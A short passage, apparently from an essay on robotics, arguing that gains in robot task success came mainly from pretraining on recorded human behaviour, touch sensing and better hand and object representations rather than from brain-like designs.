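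But the robots may lack something other than the brain's way of computing. Figure's robots completed 9 per cent of their trials without a first stage of training on a large collection of recorded human behaviour, and 56 per cent with it, while the task-specific data and other training conditions stayed the same. Much of the improvement came from giving the same kind of network more data. A sense of touch and a better way of representing hands and objects helped the other robots, and neither required a new theory of the brain. To support the replication argument, a robot with a brain-like design would have to succeed at tasks that an ordinary one with the same body, data and computing power keeps failing.
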